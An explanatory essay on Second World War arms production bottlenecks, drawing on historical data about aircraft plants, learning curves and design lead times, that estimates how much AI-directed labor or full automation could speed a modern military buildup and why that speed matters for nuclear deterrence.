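# Which Second World War production bottlenecks AI could relax, and how much faster an AI-run arms buildup could be

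## What limited war production, and what would it mean for AI to run a mobilization?

Industrial mobilization means turning a civilian economy over to making arms. The largest on record was in the United States during the Second World War, where factories built 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944. The buildup took years, and shortages persisted for most of that time. Manufacturers first lacked factory space and machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and other equipment that cut or shape metal parts. Later they lacked metal, then components, then workers. AI systems can already do some of the planning and engineering that went into that effort. Some researchers expect them to do all of it, and eventually the physical work too. How much time this would save a country arming itself now depends on which wartime delays came from a lack of skilled people and which came from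 a lack of materials, equipment or factory space.

### The American surge

On May 16, 1940, with German armies already in France, President Franklin D. Roosevelt asked Congress for money to rearm. In his *Address before a joint session of the Senate and House of Representatives* (1940), he said he wanted the country to be able to make at least 50,000 planes a year, roughly four times what its plants could then produce. According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), the request seemed fantastic at the time, but output in 1944 was nearly twice that number. The War Production Board (WPB) directed industrial production and allocated materials from January 1942, the month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

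Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts peak output in late 1943 and early 1944, when the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies together. The country built 303,717 aircraft between January 1940 and the end of the war. Tank production rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reprints cross-country estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former War Production Board economist, who valued every country's combat munitions at 1944 American prices.

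| Combat munitions, $ billion | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| US growth on the year before | – | 200% | 344% | 90% | 11% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |

The growth rates for war production look spectacular partly because production started so low. Gropman refuses to call the result a miracle. Total US industrial production rose 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 percent rise in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. The change was in how the country used its capacity. The share of national output going to war rose from less than 2 percent in 1939 to 40 percent in 1944, as car makers and others converted their plants and the government paid for new ones.

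Those new plants came before the weapons. By Gropman's figures, spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, then declined from the last quarter of that year. Output peaked more than a year later. Foreign orders before Pearl Harbor had followed the same sequence. The United States lacked production facilities, so British dollars went into investment before they bought arms, according to lecture slides from the University of Warwick.

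Growth rates flatter any country that starts from nearly nothing, so Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, used a different measure of speed. He fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each country's war output up to its peak:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a share of its peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling that output approaches, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and the size of b measures how quickly output nears the ceiling. The estimate of b was −1.80 for the United States, −1.32 for the Soviet Union and −1.01 for Britain. Those values imply that output took about 2.4 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling in the United States, 3.3 years in the Soviet Union and 4.4 in Britain. Harrison regards these gaps as fairly small. German output rose so gradually that he could fit a curve only on implausible assumptions.

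The American buildup is the easiest to learn from because the country began with almost no arms industry and built one with little interference from the enemy, since nobody bombed its factories. The other three countries faced conditions the United States did not. Britain ran so short of people and materials that the state had to direct workers to jobs, a step the United States never took. The Soviet Union moved its arms plants out of the German army's path and multiplied their output in 1941, but Harrison describes how, by the end of that year, steel, coal, electricity and transport were in such disorder that they threatened the arms plants too. Germany's experience shows that the size of a workforce is a poor guide to its output. Its aircraft workforce grew by half between 1939 and 1941, but its output of finished aircraft rose only 15 percent, which Harrison attributes to craft methods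 and to armed forces that wanted many specialized models.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits output at a given moment, so that adding more of anything else helps little. If a tank plant has enough machine tools for 100 tanks a month, enough engines for 60 and enough trained workers for 50, doubling the workforce raises output only to 60, because engines become the constraint.

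The same thing happened across the American economy, where the War Production Board concluded that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." The Board reported that after the fall of France, the difficulty was building factories and getting machine tools for them. As the tools were installed, the plants could use metal faster than the mills could supply it. When the metal arrived, components ran short, with bearings, valves or small electric motors scarce at one time and diesel engines or crankshafts at another. By 1944 the only resource in really short supply was labor, and then only for particular skills in particular plants and towns.

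This makes simple estimates of what AI could add unreliable. A shortage that looks decisive in the record of 1943 may have had little effect in 1941 because another shortage was already limiting output. A planner who removed it early would have gained little until the other shortage eased. The gains from fixing several shortages also don't simply add up, because each fix raises output only until the next limit is reached.

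### The critical path and Amdahl's law

Bottlenecks limit the rate of output, such as the number of tanks built per month. The date of the first tank depends instead on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence, which sets the shortest time in which a project can finish.

Suppose a new plant needs a building, which takes 12 months, and machine tools, which arrive 15 months after the order. Training the workers takes four months. All three can start at once, but installing and testing the tools takes another three months and can't begin until both building and tools are ready. The plant opens after 18 months. Training the workers overnight would not bring that date forward by a day, since they would be ready long before the tools. Cutting the wait for tools from 15 months to nine would help, though by three months and not six, because the building would then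 be the last thing to arrive. (The numbers are invented. Real wartime lead times, meaning the time between ordering something and receiving it in working order, varied a great deal.)

Amdahl's law puts a number on the same intuition. It takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the total time is sped up s times, then

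new time = old time × [(1 − p) + p/s]

With p at one half and s at 10, the new time is 55 percent of the old. Raising s to a million only brings it down to about 50 percent, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. The greatest possible speedup is therefore 1/(1 − p), which is twofold when p is 0.5 and tenfold when p is 0.9. Once s is large, p matters more than how capable the AI is. The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. In a project with parallel branches, p has to be a share of the critical path, and that path can shift, as it did in the plant above when the building replaced the tools as the source of delay.

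### What the limits were made of

Finding p for a war economy requires sorting the delays by cause. In 1944 the War Production Board and the armed services met to determine why certain programs kept falling behind, and they identified five main causes: too little factory capacity, too few workers with the right skills, slow deliveries of materials or components, military requirements that rose too sharply for production to adjust, and new designs. Airborne radar, tanks and planes were late mainly because of design changes, each of which required new blueprints, new orders for parts and changes to the production line. Tires were late because there were too few workers, and Navy rockets because there were too few machine tools.

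These causes fall into two groups. The first is shortages of human work and know-how, which cover labor, skills, design and management. Management includes allocating scarce inputs, which Washington got under control only with the Controlled Materials Plan of 1943. The second group is physical limits on plant, materials, energy, transport and construction time. An AI that plans and engineers well acts directly on the first group but can affect the second only indirectly, by making better use of what exists or by deciding sooner what to build.

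Some bottlenecks are hard to assign to one group. Heavy truck production fell behind in 1944 partly because foundries could not supply enough castings for axles, transmissions and engines. Classing that delay as physical would miss its cause, which was a shortage of labor at the foundries. The Board responded by putting them on its urgency list for labor.

The political decision to begin comes before any of this and belongs in neither group. Gropman counts almost four years between the first federal agency set up to study mobilization, in August 1939, and the last supervisory one, in May 1943. At the end of 1941, more than two years into the European war, five million Americans were still out of work. He thinks the country could have produced more, and sooner. The government also had to relax its peacetime buying rules. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* describes a law that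 dropped competitive bidding for some items and let the government advance up to 30 percent of a contract's cost, so that a firm could buy land and equipment before it had made anything. Better forecasts might have strengthened the case for moving early. But Roosevelt already had a fair idea of the danger in May 1940, and his obstacle was that the country didn't agree with him.

### Two questions about AI, and two kinds of AI production

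People who ask what AI could do for a mobilization often merge two questions. The historical question is what would have changed if the planners and plant managers of 1942 had had AI to advise them, but the same factories, mines and railways. Nobody can run that experiment, but wartime records show what held up each program, which puts some bounds on the answer.

The other question is about a mobilization in the 2030s, for which the wartime record is less direct evidence. In 1940 the United States had more than eight million unemployed and a huge car industry to convert. The carmaker Chrysler, for example, went on to make tanks, antiaircraft guns and gyrocompasses. A country in the 2030s may have much less spare capacity. It would also want different products, with more electronics in them, and it would have industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools from the start. A delay that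 AI could have halved in 1942 may hardly exist by then, and the worst shortage may be of a part that no wartime plant needed.

How much of the work the AI does also matters. With AI-directed labor, AI does the planning, engineering and supervision, while human workers and existing machines still do the production. A welder might get step-by-step instructions through a headset, but would still do the welding. Only this version makes sense for 1942. Under full automation, AI-controlled machines also do the physical work, including building more machines, so factories can produce the workforce.

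Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that full automation would follow once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, because a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He expects very fast growth after that, and concludes that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. But he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for making more are in short supply, a shortage American planners also faced in 1940.

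### Why the speed of a buildup matters

A few years' difference in the speed of a buildup matters much more if the aim is to disarm a nuclear power than if it is only to hold a large stock of arms. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the whole arsenal at once, by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by building missile defenses good enough to stop any weapons that were left. Destroying or blocking the weapons by force of numbers would take a large counterforce fleet of satellites, interceptors, missiles and uncrewed vehicles. The size needed is hard to estimate, but the fleet would have to work almost perfectly. Lalwani's co-author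 Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in the same interview that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could be enough to make the attack fail.

The rival would take countermeasures in the meantime. Winter-Levy expects jamming, decoys and false sensor data, including recordings of submarines played underwater. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, list more alarming options. A threatened state could give more people the authority to launch, or rig its arsenal to fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It might also hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there. Goldstein and Salib consider these options extraordinarily dangerous but think a frightened government might choose them.

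Some of these measures would need new hardware, but passing launch authority down the chain of command mostly takes an order. The American buildup took two years from Pearl Harbor to peak output, and about three and a half from Roosevelt's speech. On that schedule, a rival that noticed the new factories would have ample time to respond. Lalwani allows that very sudden progress in AI could change this. But if the fleet still has to be built, that progress would have to speed up manufacturing as well as improve software.

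## How far did shortages of workers and skills hold output back, and could AI supply them?

American rearmament began with millions of people unemployed, and labor became scarce only after the government had committed to most of its new factories. Fairchild and Grossman (1959), in *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, date the change to 1943, when the War Department's vague worry about labor turned into a sense of immediate danger. Even then, the country as a whole had enough workers. Some of the worst local shortages were on the Pacific coast, where shipyards and aircraft factories had both expanded rapidly and were hiring from the same population.

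### A shortage in Seattle

In February 1943 the head of Boeing warned Roosevelt that the company's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 heavy bomber, would miss its summer schedule without more workers. By June the plant was 30 planes behind, and by August it needed 2,300 people immediately and another 8,500 within three months. Yet by the US Employment Service's count, it had already found Boeing 29,000 workers since January 1941. The War Manpower Commission, the civilian agency in charge of labor supply, concluded that Boeing's main problem was keeping workers, and its executive director compared further recruiting to "pouring water down a rat hole." The Army's investigators disagreed and blamed the commission for sending too few workers.

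Low pay had a lot to do with the labor shortage at Seattle's aircraft plants. Beginners there earned 67.5 cents an hour, while the shipyards paid beginners 95 cents. Boeing couldn't match the shipyards without government approval, because wages were frozen. The Army sent two officers to reduce bureaucratic delays, and Boeing sent out 13 recruiting teams, but Fairchild and Grossman think the drive would have failed without a pay adjustment. The Army also tried to free workers by taking other business out of the city. In July it ended 16 contracts, which released about 2,000 people, but only a few of them took jobs in the critical plants.

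Boeing was an extreme case of a general problem. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), a study of the wartime aircraft industry, reports that absence averaged 6 percent and peaked at nearly 10 percent in the median plant at the end of 1943. On the day after Christmas that year, more than a quarter of Boeing's employees stayed away. About 4 percent of aircraft workers quit each month. If all workers are equally likely to quit, a plant at that rate loses a quarter of its original workforce in seven months, along with what it spent training them.

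Meanwhile, other towns had workers to spare. In the fall of 1943 the Army closed six small arms ammunition plants and cut back others, which put more than 35,000 people out of work. Two of the six were in cities that already had a substantial labor surplus. Better forecasts could have helped, but workers would still have had to move and to want the new jobs.

### Building bombers without craftsmen

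Skills were in shorter supply than workers, and manufacturers coped mainly by making the work require less skill. Skilled craftsmen had built the first B-17s. When war came, many of them enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory, including the first women it had hired for such jobs. From February 1942 the number of workers directly building the plane stayed around 17,000, because people left as fast as the company could hire. Output per hour nevertheless rose 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. When the plant was at its best, many of its workers had only a year or two of factory experience.

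In a 1999 case study that Ilzetzki draws on, Kazuhiro Mishina found the explanation in how Boeing organized work at the plant. The company split the assembly area into a growing number of small sections, so more people could work on a plane at once without getting in each other's way. It closed the central stockroom for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins. Templates and illustrated instructions made mistakes less likely.

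Other manufacturers also made jobs easier to learn. Douglas Aircraft, in Santa Monica, replaced conventional blueprints with three-dimensional cutaway drawings that workers could follow without much training. North American's plant in Kansas City divided its B-25 bomber into five sections, and each section into assemblies, smaller assemblies and parts. A new worker had to learn only one of the resulting jobs.

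All of this still took skilled people to decide where to divide the plane, draw the pictures, design the templates and make sure that thousands of parts arrived in the right order. According to the official history of the Army Air Forces, which Ilzetzki quotes, sending work out to small feeder plants let manufacturers use unskilled labor but put a heavier burden on management. That burden was mostly planning and paperwork, so AI looks better suited to relieving it than any other part of the skill shortage.

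### The learning curve

Manufacturers also needed fewer hours per unit as they made more units. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that, for a given plane in a given plant, the fall follows a regular pattern, now known as the learning curve or Wright's law:

unit hours = a·N^(−b)

Here N is the number of units the plant has made so far, a is the hours the first unit took, and b measures how quickly the hours per unit fall. Every doubling of N multiplies the hours per unit by 2^(−b).

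The economist Peter Thompson's estimates of b for Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, include 0.26 and 0.21. If the first ship took a million hours, a round number chosen for the example, then with b at 0.26 the second would take 835,000, the fourth 697,000 and the hundredth about 302,000. With b at 0.21, the hundredth would take 380,000. The hours per ship fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because each doubling of the total built requires twice as many additional ships as the last.

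The learning curve only describes a correlation between experience and productivity, so it doesn't show that building more ships was the only way to speed up improvement. Yards were also buying equipment and changing in other ways as they built more ships. When Thompson collected better data on equipment, he found that earlier studies had greatly overstated learning and that most of the rise in output per hour came from added capital. A 1945 study of shipyards by Allan Searle found that the speed of improvement varied more from yard to yard than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered a good deal.

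Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to separate the effect of experience on costs from that of general progress. This is very hard in peacetime. Falling prices attract more buyers, so lower costs can cause higher output as well as the reverse. When output grows steadily, experience and time also rise together, so there is no way to tell which is lowering costs. The war helped with both problems, because military needs largely determined demand, and production rose sharply, leveled off and then fell.

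They collected 152 monthly series on labor productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data on more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. About half of the average fall in costs was associated with experience in making the particular product, and the other half with a time trend common to all products. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, one of their examples, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor hours per car kept falling, as expected if experience matters more than the current rate of output.

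Mishina found that productivity at Boeing stopped growing when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues report that this result doesn't hold across their wider data. They also found that some products got much cheaper as experience grew, while others hardly did. They leave open what experience consists of, since it could include deliberate research and redesign that happened to grow along with output.

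### Learning under pressure

Ilzetzki's study comes closer to identifying the causes. He used the monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to file with the Army Air Forces, which cover 61 plants and 83 models. He treats each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as a production line. According to his 2023 working paper of the same title, the reports gave the hours of labor in the last plane each line delivered that month, including subcontractors' work, as well as the floor space in use and the number of shifts. From these he calculated total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital combined. TFP rises when a plant makes more planes with the same hours of labor and the same space.

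His first finding was that the lines that had built the most planes by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. This is a problem for the older learning curves. The government had good reason to place orders with plants that could deliver, so some plants may have gained experience because they were productive, but the usual calculation would still attribute their productivity to experience.

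To get around this, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that had nothing to do with how good a particular plant was. He sorted planes into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted each production line's orders from the number of planes of the same type that all the other plants were building that month. Those totals depended on military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, which was beyond the range of fighter escorts. The losses convinced commanders that bombers needed escorts, so a fighter plant could expect more orders however well it was run.

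With orders predicted in this way, he estimated

change in productivity after h months = β × predicted orders + controls

The controls account for permanent differences between lines, anything that affected all lines in the same month, and production over the previous six months. Productivity and orders are in logarithms, so β is the percentage rise in productivity that follows a 1 percent rise in orders. After 12 months, β was about 0.5.

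| Effect of 1% more orders after 12 months | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | +0.51% | +0.50% |
| Plants with more slack | +0.28% | +0.27% |
| Plants near capacity | +0.52% | +0.50% |

The first row comes from a separate calculation, so it isn't an average of the other two. Plants count as near capacity if their capacity utilization, or how intensively they used their buildings and equipment, was above the median at the start of the war. These plants gained almost twice as much as the others from the same increase in orders, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity."

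The average effect is fairly solid, since it holds when he controls for equipment investment, plant age and cumulative output. The gap between the two groups of plants is less certain, because plants were not randomly assigned to run near capacity. When he replaces utilization at the start of the war with a measure that varies by month, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish the gap from zero.

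Many plants switched from building planes one at a time to line production. Plants also outsourced more work, and in the median plant the share of hours done in feeder plants rose from 10 percent to 30 percent. When orders rose, plants near capacity outsourced more, while those with slack did not. Managers also tried to improve attendance. In Kansas City, North American gave war bonds to the workers with the best records and rearranged shifts to allow more time off, and absence fell from 8.2 percent in January 1943 to an average of 3.2 percent by 1945. Bell Aircraft built hundreds of houses next to its plant in Marietta, Georgia, ran day care centers and bused in workers from as far as 60 miles away.

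Little of this was new. Car makers had used line production for decades, and aircraft companies had held back because it cost too much at peacetime volumes. An AI adviser that recommended it to them in 1938 would have suggested something they had already considered. Once the orders came, though, good advice could have shortened the changeover.

These improvements may have been exceptions within manufacturing. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, and argues that the attention to learning by doing has obscured the damage. A plant can get better at building bombers while the economy as a whole gets less out of its workers and machines, because many of them have switched from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. If this explains the decline, the country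 lost considerable output early in the learning curve, and skipping that stage would have been worth more than the gains at individual plants suggest.

### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the manual work. This is the largest published claim for what AI could do with human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and tell them how to improve. The AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories.

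Forethought's estimate multiplies three gains. Better instructions would double each worker's output, since studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organization would triple firms' output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The number of manual workers would also double as AI took over office jobs and the people who had held them moved to physical work. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It describes the calculation as rough and the size of each gain as uncertain.

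The wartime plants offer some support for the first two numbers, which together imply a sixfold rise in output per worker. Boeing's output per hour reached 3.4 times its level at the time of Pearl Harbor. Part of that gain came from equipment, since capital per worker rose by 60 percent. If capital has a weight of one third in production, as Ilzetzki assumes, the extra equipment explains a factor of about 1.2 and leaves a factor of 2.9 for better methods. Output per hour almost tripled in two and a half years at North American's plant in Kansas City, and rose sevenfold in less than two years at Bell's plant in Marietta.

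These are success stories, however, and they started from a low base. Marietta was a new plant learning to build a new bomber, and the aircraft industry of 1940 still worked largely by hand. A modern car or electronics factory adopted most of the wartime improvements long ago, so it has less to gain from the same kind of advice. Results for the whole airframe industry are also more modest. From January 1942 to the peak, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5 times and the number of planes 3.5 times, which implies that TFP rose about 35 percent. Measured by the weight of the planes, the rise was roughly 250 percent, because later planes were much bigger. The true rise was probably between the two, since a heavier plane takes more work to build, but not in proportion to its weight.

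The sixfold figure also includes some double counting. The most productive firms owed their lead partly to better workers, and probably to better machines and products too, so multiplying the gap between firms by the gap between workers counts the better workers twice. Worker and plant productivity were similarly linked at Boeing, where a new hire with a template and an illustrated instruction sheet became more productive because the plant had become better organized.

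Hours worked in airframe plants more than doubled during the war, which is a precedent for doubling manual workers within a single industry. But those plants could draw on the unemployed, women who had not worked in factories before, and workers from other industries. Forethought's argument requires a similar increase across the whole economy, and the new workers would be former office staff, who might live far from the factories and might not want the jobs. Even when the Army released 2,000 people who already did industrial work in Seattle during the war, most of them went elsewhere.

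Even willing and well-instructed workers would need something to work with. A standard formula for production, which Ilzetzki also uses, gives an idea of how much this matters:

output = z × labor^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Here z is total factor productivity (TFP). If the workforce doubles and each worker becomes twice as productive, the effective quantity of labor rises fourfold. With the same machines, output then rises by a factor of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5. If better organization also triples z, output rises by a factor of about 7.6, rather than 12 (4 × 3). This estimate is generous because extra labor can substitute for machines indefinitely in the formula, whereas in practice a second welder without a torch adds very little. However, the formula also leaves out some extra output that wartime plants could get by running their machines for more hours a day.

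The formula also leaves out materials. Careful workers waste less aluminum, but each bomber still needs a set amount, so ten times as many bombers would need almost ten times as much. Forethought's estimate covers the whole economy, so mines and smelters would presumably become more productive too, but a tenfold gain there is doubtful because their output depends so heavily on furnaces and power. If every wartime riveter had produced twice as much, the metal shortage would have come sooner.

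### What advice could do without more hands

For the first units of a new weapon, advice could save a great deal of labor. Suppose an AI could teach a new shipyard, on its first day, everything a yard normally learns from building its first hundred ships. On the Liberty ship curve with b at 0.26, the yard would save 56 percent of the labor on its first ten ships but only 25 percent over the first hundred, because most of those ships come after the steep part of the curve. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the improvement came from equipment that advice can't supply. Savings on the first ten would still matter a lot to a country rushing to field something it has never built before.

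Better methods could also have made up for missing workers, at least in some plants. The 10,800 people Boeing wanted in August 1943 equalled a little under two-thirds of its direct workforce. Raising output per hour by the same proportion would have had roughly the same effect as hiring them, provided that parts kept arriving. Over the whole war, Boeing raised output per hour by much more than that with about the same number of workers. An AI that could produce the drawings, job instructions and parts schedules in weeks might have brought some of this gain forward by a year or more. It would also have reduced the output lost to turnover, because replacements could have become useful sooner.

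Ilzetzki's figure implies that doubling a plant's orders would raise its output per hour by about 40 percent after a year, though this extrapolates well beyond the changes the figure was estimated from. The plant would still need about 40 percent more hours of work to meet the orders. If AI doubled the productivity gain to 80 percent, the plant would still need 11 percent more hours, even if nothing else ran short.

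An AI adviser also could not have fixed much of what kept workers away from war plants. Boeing already knew in 1942 that people were leaving for the shipyards, but only the government could approve higher pay. Fairchild and Grossman list nine bodies involved in setting up and running a single child care center. Better paperwork might have sped up the request, but someone still had to approve it and build the center. In 1944, when labor was scarcest, more than two million American workers went on strike.

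Better instructions can do little to raise output in other jobs. Before the Boeing crisis, the Army had sent similar teams to find workers for Seattle's transport system and for the mines that produced metals such as copper. Even with a better timetable, each bus would still have needed a driver. Better methods might have raised output somewhat at the foundries that held up truck production, but workers still had to pour and clean the castings. To fill those jobs without people, a country would need robots, most of which it would first have to build.

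## How much time went into design, tooling and design changes, and how much of it could AI save?

Boeing could train beginners to build the B-17 because the plane already existed. It had first flown in 1935, so Boeing had years to find its faults before large orders arrived. Mensforth, vice-chairman of the aircraft maker Westland, wrote in *Airframe Production* just after the war that a new aircraft took three to five years from the start of design to the first deliveries to British squadrons. Some of that time went on calculation, drawing and paperwork, which AI could do much faster. The rest went on building prototypes, flying them and cutting metal for tools.

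### From specification to squadron

An air force first specified the speed, range and bomb load it wanted. Aircraft firms submitted outline designs, and the winner built a prototype largely by hand. Test pilots flew it while draftsmen redrew every part in enough detail for a factory to make it. Toolmakers then made the jigs, which hold parts in position during assembly, and the dies, which a press uses to shape sheet metal. Production started slowly, with many corrections to the drawings and tools.

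In peacetime the British Air Ministry allowed the following times for each stage.

| Stage | Small aircraft, months | Large aircraft, months |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 5 | 6 |
| Competitive bids and prototype order | 8 | 10 |
| Building the prototype | 12 | 24 |
| Testing the prototype | 9 | 16 |
| Development order | 13 | 17 |
| Development trials | 12 | 12 |
| Production order | 6 | 10 |
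| Total | 65 | 95 |

Specifications and bids took between a sixth and a fifth of the total, and tests and trials took about 30 percent. The other stages mixed desk work with building aircraft.

Officials shortened this timetable considerably without any new technology. They often skipped the competition and gave the job to one firm, and they ordered some planes in quantity before a prototype had flown. Early bombers had taken up to seven years to develop. The heavy bombers that Britain developed during the war still took at least four years, and fighters took nearly as long. An AI adviser in 1940 could therefore have saved less time than the peacetime figures suggest.

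Contracting paperwork returned after the war. Planes, a newsletter of the American aircraft industry, put the time to develop a typical postwar fighter at 48 months. For about seven and a half of those months, firms prepared quotations and the Air Force chose one and awarded a design contract.

### Two American bombers

Even a plane that another company had already designed could take years to reach full production. Consolidated's B-24 heavy bomber had been flying for about a year when the Army Air Corps decided, at the end of 1940, that Ford should help build it at a huge new plant at Willow Run, Michigan. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Ford delivered its first complete B-24 in September 1942. Ford's output peaked at 428 a month in August 1944, about 44 months after the decision.

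Part of the delay came from building and equipping the plant, but Ford also had to work out exactly what to build. It received drawings for only about 80 percent of the plane, and some of them contradicted one another. Its engineers turned the original 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. In September 1943 the Army's Materiel Command had so little faith in Ford's schedule that it suggested the government take over the plant's management. The official account of these difficulties relies partly on *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (Lilley 1946), a report by a Harvard team.

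Boeing had to design the B-29 from scratch. The Air Corps wanted a bomber with a longer range than any before it, and Boeing added a pressurized cabin and remotely controlled guns. Ortensie's *FLASHBACK*, an article for the Air Force Materiel Command, gives the main dates.

| Step | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Air Corps asks four firms for designs | January 1940 | 0 |
| Contract for two prototypes ready for approval | August 1940 | 7 |
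| Test flights reveal engine trouble | September–December 1942 | 32–35 |
| First production planes | July 1943 | 42 |
| First raid on Japan from China | June 1944 | 53 |

The firms had to bid twice because their first designs neglected armor, gun controls and leakproof fuel tanks, all of which the fighting in Europe had shown to be essential.

Ford thus needed almost as long to bring an existing bomber to peak output as the country needed to design a new one and send it into action. The comparison is inexact because B-29 production was still far from its peak when the bomber entered action in June 1944. Even so, Ford clearly did not avoid most of the wait by starting with a finished design.

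### Drawings and tools

According to Mensforth, one single-seat fighter took 92,000 hours of engineering work up to the prototype's first flight and 180,000 by the time the production drawings were complete. One heavy bomber took 346,000 hours to reach the first point and 593,000 to reach the second. Much of the engineering work therefore came after engineers had settled the basic design, while they worked out how a factory could make it.

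British firms usually had only 100 to 130 draftsmen. Mensforth thought design staffs were "undoubtedly" too small and that larger ones would have shortened development substantially, which is good evidence that drawing offices were often on the critical path. But he suggested raising total staff by only about a quarter, and worried that in American design departments, with 1,000 to 3,000 people, the best engineers might end up as administrators.

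Ritchie's doctoral thesis, *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, describes how a shortage of designers affected the Hampden, a twin-engined bomber. In December 1934 the chief draftsman at its maker, Handley Page, complained that the firm had spent a considerable sum without producing one finished drawing, because the design kept changing. The prototype flew in 1936 after 180,000 hours of technical work, just over half the eventual total. In September 1937 the Air Ministry decided to change the armament, so engineers had to redesign the whole front fuselage. They completed the detailed drawings in August 1938, the month Handley Page delivered the first production plane.

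The firm could spare at most 69 draftsmen for the Hampden. At 50 hours a week, they would have needed about two years for the roughly 340,000 hours of design work. An AI that did this work in days would have saved less than two years, because other people were building and testing the prototype for much of that time. But it would have given toolmakers their drawings much earlier.

Ritchie points out that toolmakers couldn't begin until designs had settled. An airframe had 5,000 to 10,000 parts that needed their own tools, at least two each on average. By the time the first production plane of a new type flew, British firms had typically spent at least three times as much on toolmaking as on manufacturing. Some of these firms received jigs and tools more than a year late. AI could design the tools and plan the sequence of operations as each drawing was finished, but skilled workers would still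 have to cut and fit the metal, on machine tools that were themselves scarce.

### Freezing a design or changing it

Elaborate tools paid off only over a long run of identical planes. The aircraft company Bristol calculated that it needed to build 400 planes before its most expensive tools were worthwhile, and data for parts of the Spitfire fighter give a figure of 500 or more. Manufacturers therefore wanted the armed forces to stop changing the designs.

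American firms asked for this in 1940. According to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, the Air Corps hoped to build its program around a few proven models, but combat made that impossible. Crews wanted more guns, armor and fuel, as well as better radios and target-finding equipment. A plane for the desert also needed different protection from one for the Arctic. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed making 500 fighters a day in car factories, which would have depended on a fixed design. The official historians thought that freezing the models of 1940 on that scale might have been disastrous.

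Changes that would have made a plane easier to build were also hard to fit in. In 1936 the aircraft maker Richard Fairey offered to redesign the Battle, a light bomber, for "really large quantities." The Air Ministry refused because this would have delayed the first deliveries. For the same reason, it passed up simplifications to the Wellington, which became the most numerous British bomber of the war. This is one of the clearest openings for AI, which could have designed the simpler version while the factory was making the first one, when the drawing office was too overstretched to do so.

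The American solution was to keep building a standard plane and make changes after it left the assembly line. The first modification center opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Twenty-eight centers operated during the war, though never all at once, and airlines ran many of them because the plane makers were too busy. Cheyenne alone altered 5,736 of the 12,677 B-17s built, according to Hangar Thirteen, a website about the plane.

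At their peak the centers employed more than 45,000 people, equal to about 2 percent of the aircraft industry's workforce at the end of 1943. This figure excludes military depots, including two in the European theater that employed some 28,000 men and by 1944 spent most of their effort on modifications. Modifying a plane took anywhere from a dozen to many hundreds of hours, and sometimes far more. One plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build needed another 8,000 hours of alterations.

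British factories generally made changes on the line and put up with the disruption. From 1942 to 1944, fighters and heavy bombers in large-scale production averaged six to ten important modifications a month. They also had small changes and corrections to drawings, as many as 15,000 or 20,000 on some types.

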